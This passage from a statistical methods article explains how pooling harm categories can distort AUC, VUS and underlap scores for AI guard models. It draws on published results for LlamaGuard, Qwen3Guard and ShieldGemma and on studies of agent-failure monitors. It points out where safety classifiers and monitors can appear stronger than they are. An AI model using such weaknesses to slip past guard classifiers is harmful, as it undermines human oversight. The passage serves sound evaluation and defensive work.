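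Let w_kg be the share of class k that comes from category g, and f_kg the density of those texts' scores. The pooled density of class k is the sum of w_kg f_kg over the categories. The maximum of several sums is never larger than the sum of the maximums, so

pooled UNL ≤ Σ_g ∫ max over k of {w_kg f_kg(x)} dx.

The right-hand side is the UNL of the score and the category taken together. If every class has the same mix of categories, this joint UNL is the average of the categories' own UNLs, weighted by category size. Pooling can then lower UNL below that average, as it did in the first two examples, but cannot raise it above.

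If the mixes differ, the category carries information about the class, and the right-hand side can be larger than the average. The category accounts for all of the separation in the third example, where the two-class UNL is 1 within each category, 1.69 for the pooled scores, and 1.80 for score and category together.

An evaluator can correct for different category mixes by weighting the texts so that each category makes up the same share of every class. In the third example, this returns the pooled AUC to 0.50 and the OVL to 1. It does not change the results in the first two examples, where the mixes were already equal and the problem comes from the scores.

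### Pairs within and between categories

For AUC, the effect of pooling can be written as an exact formula. Some of the pairs behind a pooled AUC contain two texts from the same category, and the others contain texts from different categories. If w is the share of same-category pairs, then

pooled AUC = w × within-category AUC + (1 − w) × between-category AUC.

With S_g safe and U_g unsafe texts in category g, the share is

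w = Σ_g S_g U_g / [(Σ_g S_g) × (Σ_g U_g)].

The within-category AUC is the average of the categories' AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs in each category. In the third example, w is 0.18, the within-category AUC is 0.50 and the between-category AUC is 0.971, so the result is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.971 = 0.886.

The more categories there are, the less the within-category AUC affects the pooled AUC. With 12 equally large categories and the same class mix in each, only one pair in 12 comes from a single category. For VUS, only one trio in 144 does.

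Two 2026 studies used this decomposition on other prediction tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined monitors that track an AI agent as it works and predict whether it will fail. Developers want such monitors so they can stop failing runs early. The test data contain repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, which correspond to texts from one category.

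One of their illustrations uses two programming tasks with ten attempts each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.900, but its AUC within each task is 0.5 because all attempts at the same task get the same score. The arithmetic is the same as for ranking by category in the third example.

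In the full data, more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different combinations of task and model. On one collection with 17 models, a predictor using only a task's difficulty tier and subject area had a pooled AUC of 0.826. On the same collection, monitors that used the beginning of the run had pooled AUCs of 0.732 to 0.752, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within a task.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern when predicting whether a language model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. A reconstruction of an earlier predictor, which used the model's internal activity after four tokens, had a pooled AUC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUC of 0.496. Bulut also points out that w is zero when a data set has only one attempt per problem. Even a high pooled AUC then includes no same-problem comparisons.

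Neither study tests safety classifiers, and the shares would be less extreme for harm categories, which are few and large. For example, the validation set of Abdelnasser and colleagues has 120 responses in each of 12 categories, with 33 to 69 unsafe responses per category. These counts give a w of 8%, so 92% of the pairs used to compute a pooled AUC would compare responses from different categories.

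Ranking these responses only by how common unsafe ones are in their category would give an AUC of about 0.61, which is modest because the sampling kept the categories fairly balanced. Without such balancing, the mix of classes can differ greatly across categories. For example, in strict mode, Qwen3Guard flagged 62.7% of the Arabic model Karnak 1's answers to standard Arabic prompts about intellectual property, but 7.2% of its answers to prompts about hate.

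Between-category pairs are useful when moderators work through one queue sorted by score. A death threat should rank above a harmless question about copyright, and the pooled AUC reflects this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues similarly found that task difficulty was useful for deciding which tasks to allocate computation to. But a company that wants to know whether a guard can distinguish a threat from a crime report needs the within-category figure. A baseline that uses only the category takes little computation and shows how much of a pooled AUC could come from topic alone.

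### Evidence from guard models

Published results show large differences between categories, though most are based on verdicts at one threshold. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, the 19 guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation on texts about Instagram's rules.

The results for LlamaGuard 2 suggest that its scores are high in some domains and low in others. In law, it caught 86.6% of the unsafe texts, but its F1 was 62.2. Flagging every text in a balanced test set would give an F1 of 66.7, so it must have flagged most of the safe legal texts too. In code, it caught only 36.0% of the unsafe texts. Its F1 of 51.0 was close to 52.9, the highest possible value at that recall, so it flagged few of the safe texts.

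This resembles the second example, in which a single threshold is too low for one category and too high for another. The comparison is fairly well controlled because Kang and colleagues made the safe texts by rewriting unsafe ones while keeping the topic, and aimed for equal numbers of both.

ShieldGemma 2B may be a more extreme case. On cybersecurity texts, it had a recall of 40.0% and an F1 of 26.8. An F1 that low is impossible at that recall if a balanced test set is scored as a whole, but it is possible if the figures are averages over categories. If the model flagged every text in two-fifths of the categories and none in the rest, its average recall would be 40% and its average F1 would be 26.7. This explanation is inferred from two numbers, but it also fits the model's results on code.

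On the human-labelled responses of Abdelnasser and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's recall in strict mode ranged from 81.4% for defamation to 100% for sex-related crimes. These rates are hard to compare because the team chose about half of the responses in each category from those that at least one of three guards had flagged. The reported figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged exactly 60 of the 120 responses in 11 of the 12 categories. The selection has less effect on how often a flagged or passed response was truly unsafe.

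| Category | Unsafe among flagged | Unsafe among passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 35 of 36 (97%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Intellectual property | 57 of 60 (95%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Violent crimes | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Hate | 38 of 60 (63%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Sex-related crimes | 33 of 60 (55%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 29 of 60 (48%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

The same verdict is more reliable in some categories than in others. A flag on a response about defamation was nearly always right, while a flag on one about child sexual exploitation was wrong about half the time. The classifier may score sexual topics too high, or real violations may be less common in those categories. We can't tell these explanations apart from the verdicts alone.

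Differences between guards are easier to interpret because all the guards classified the same responses. Llama Guard 4 caught 42.0% of the unsafe responses about intellectual property and 4.8% of those about hate. PolyGuard (unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark of almost the same name) caught 1.4% of those about intellectual property and 16.7% of those about hate. A category that is relatively easy for one guard can be the hardest for another, so correcting test results for a category's general difficulty would not be enough.

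None of this shows that the order of the classes changes between categories. F1 can differ between categories because all scores shift, the classes overlap more, or the share of unsafe texts differs. Both studies also used answer keys with only two classes, so their results cannot show where controversial texts fall.

Testing whether the middle class's scores shift between harm categories requires scores for texts of all three classes in each category, with labels that don't come from the guard under test. If a study published the score, label and category of every text, readers could plot the cumulative curves for each category and check for a shift.

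### Reporting results by category

The simplest remedy is a table with one row per category, listing the pairwise AUCs, the VUS and the UNL. In the first example, the AUC of 0.079 in category B would show that the order is reversed. The UNL alone would not show this, because it is 2.37 in both categories.

Averaging the rows can hide the problem again. The AUCs of unsafe over controversial texts are 0.921 and 0.079, which average to 0.50, the same as the pooled value. The within-category AUC in the decomposition is also an average of this kind, so it excludes comparisons between categories but doesn't show whether the categories have similar AUCs.

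The choice of weights also affects the combined score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) summarises its results with the unweighted mean of the AUCs for four parts of a benchmark instead of the pooled AUC, so a part with 250 questions counts as much as one with 1,480. Weighting harm categories equally keeps a rare but serious harm from being swamped by more common ones, but makes the combined score noisier.

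A company that must not fail badly at any kind of harm can report its worst category alongside the average, but the lowest of many estimates is biased downwards. If 12 categories all have a true VUS of 0.843 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.024, the lowest estimate will be about 0.04 too low on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by picking the worst category on one half of the test set and measuring its VUS on the other. In a very small category, a low VUS or a high UNL may be noise.

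Safe texts can be hard to assign to a harm category. A recipe, for instance, is not a safe example of any particular harm. Abdelnasser and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each response the category of the harmful prompt that led to it, and Kang and colleagues avoid it because each of their safe texts is a rewritten unsafe one. Many test sets have only a general collection of safe texts. Comparing each category's unsafe texts with that collection gives results by category, but a guard can still score well by recognising the topic.

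### UNL that varies with the category

The underlap paper, *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability*, treats the same problem in medicine with a covariate-specific UNL. A covariate is a variable that may change the score distributions, such as a patient's age. The definition replaces each density with the density at a given covariate value. With harm category g as the covariate, it reads

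UNL(g) = ∫ max{f_S(x | g), f_C(x | g), f_U(x | g)} dx.

An evaluator could estimate this separately for each category. The paper's method instead fits one model per class to the data from all covariate values. Each model is again a mixture of normal curves. The curves' means and weights can change with the covariate, but their spreads do not. If category is the covariate, data from larger categories could help estimate the shape of the score distributions in smaller ones. The method can also use several covariates at once, such as category and language.

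The paper reports tests of the method on simulated data with a covariate x between −1 and 1. In one scenario, the means of the three classes are 0.25 + x, 1 + 1.5x and 2.5 + 4x, so the third class has the lowest mean at x = −1 and the highest at x = 1. The method recovered the true UNL across the whole range, and its 95% credible intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In two harder scenarios with curved relationships, the intervals missed the true value more often at some values of x.

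The paper then used the method to estimate UNL for four markers in its Alzheimer's data, between the ages of 55 and 91. For the hypometabolic convergence index (HCI), UNL fell from about 2.1 to 1.6 with age. For phosphorylated tau, a protein measured in spinal fluid, it fell from about 1.95 to 1.3 in men. Sex made almost no difference.

For phosphorylated tau and a related tau marker, the UNL computed without accounting for age lay outside the credible band of the age-specific UNL over a wide range of ages. Using this UNL for everyone would underrate these markers in younger people and overrate them in older people. Age may also affect which marker is best. HCI did better than Abeta at most ages, but Abeta was slightly ahead in women between about 55 and 63, where the estimates were very uncertain.

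A guard's pooled UNL could mislead in the same way, making a weak category look acceptable and a strong one mediocre. The first two examples are worse than the Alzheimer's case, because in those two examples the pooled UNL is lower than the UNL of every individual category.

VUS can also be adjusted for covariates, but the existing method, from 2022, assumes that the expected order holds at every covariate value, as the underlap paper notes. That is a strong assumption with a dozen or more harm categories. Plain VUS estimates for each category don't depend on this assumption, as long as the reader takes a value below 1/6 as a sign of a wrong order.

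### Thresholds for each category

Reporting results by category shows the problem, and setting separate thresholds for each category can often fix it. In the second example, subtracting 3 from every score in the higher-scoring category restores the full separation, so one pair of thresholds then works for both categories.

In the first example, the rule for category B would have to give some texts a milder verdict than texts with lower scores. Before adopting such a rule, a developer should check the labels and consider retraining the safety classifier. If the reversal is real, the developer can replace the raw score with class probabilities fitted separately for each category, which gives moderators a scale that has the same meaning in every category.

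Category thresholds can also reflect how serious errors are in each category. For example, the threshold can be lower for weapons than for copyright even if the scores in both have the same distributions.

A new version of a guard can make the thresholds for some categories unsuitable without affecting others. Kang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard's F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth, while its F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. Developers who use category thresholds should recheck all of them after an update.

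### When the category is unknown

Test texts come with a category, but live traffic doesn't. The guard has to work out the category itself or do without.

Many guards already return a harm category, and even an imperfect guess at the category can help. In the second example, with equally common classes, suppose a separate classifier identifies the right category 90% of the time, regardless of the text's class or score. Category thresholds then classify 74% of texts correctly, compared with 79% when the category is known and 57% with one pair of thresholds for all texts. In this example, category thresholds do better than the single pair whenever the guess is more accurate than a coin toss.

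However, if the classifier assigns a safe text from the higher-scoring category to the lower-scoring one, the thresholds of 1 and 3 will almost certainly flag it as controversial or unsafe. A developer should test category assignment and thresholding together, using the guessed categories, because results based on the true categories will look too good.

A softer method weights the categories by their probability. Suppose a text scores 3. In the lower category, it would almost certainly be controversial or unsafe, with equal chances of each. In the higher category, it would be safe with 88% probability. For each class, the method multiplies the density at 3 in each category by the probability of that category and adds the results. It then rescales the three totals to sum to 1. If the text has a 90% chance of belonging to the higher category before its score is considered, this gives 79% for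 safe, 16% for controversial and 5% for unsafe. Without any information about the category, the figures would be 43%, 31% and 26%, and a cautious company would probably send the text for review.

If the category cannot be guessed, decisions should be based on the pooled distributions, because they show how informative the score is without the category. The pool should have the same mix of categories as the live traffic. A threshold chosen on a benchmark with 12 equally large categories may be far from the best one for a service where nearly all harmful texts are of one kind.

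### When a text fits several categories

A message can threaten someone and publish their address at the same time, but test sets often assign each message only one category of harm. One source that Abdelnasser and colleagues used had ratings for eight kinds of harm, and they kept only the highest-rated kind for each prompt. This simplifies the table, but a prompt that contains several harms then counts as evidence about only one of them.

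An evaluator can instead give each text a separate label for every category and compute the results for each label. In live use, the guard can apply the thresholds of every category that fits the text and keep the strictest verdict. This rule increases false alarms. If each of 12 checks wrongly flags 2% of safe texts, and the mistakes are independent, the guard flags about 22% of safe texts overall. The increase is smaller when the checks tend to flag the same safe texts.

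Ranking such texts on one scale raises a further problem, which Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*. They study how to build one ranking from several yes-or-no labels in general, without testing safety classifiers. One natural approach is to maximise the sum of the AUCs for the separate labels. They show that the best score is then a weighted sum of the labels' probabilities, in which a label that applies to a share π of texts gets the weight

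1 / [π(1 − π)].

Rare labels therefore get large weights. If 10% of texts violate the privacy rules and 1% violate the weapons rules, the weights are about 11 and 101. A text with a 12% chance of violating only the weapons rules then ranks above one with a 90% chance of violating only the privacy rules. Lukasik and colleagues call this effect "label dictatorship".

They prefer to add up the labels first and train the score to rank texts by the total, with a larger penalty for misordering texts whose totals are further apart. The best score is then the unweighted sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of violated rules. This ranks the likely privacy violation, at 0.90, above the weapons text, at 0.12. A company may well want the weapons text first, but it should then base the weight on the damage weapons can do.
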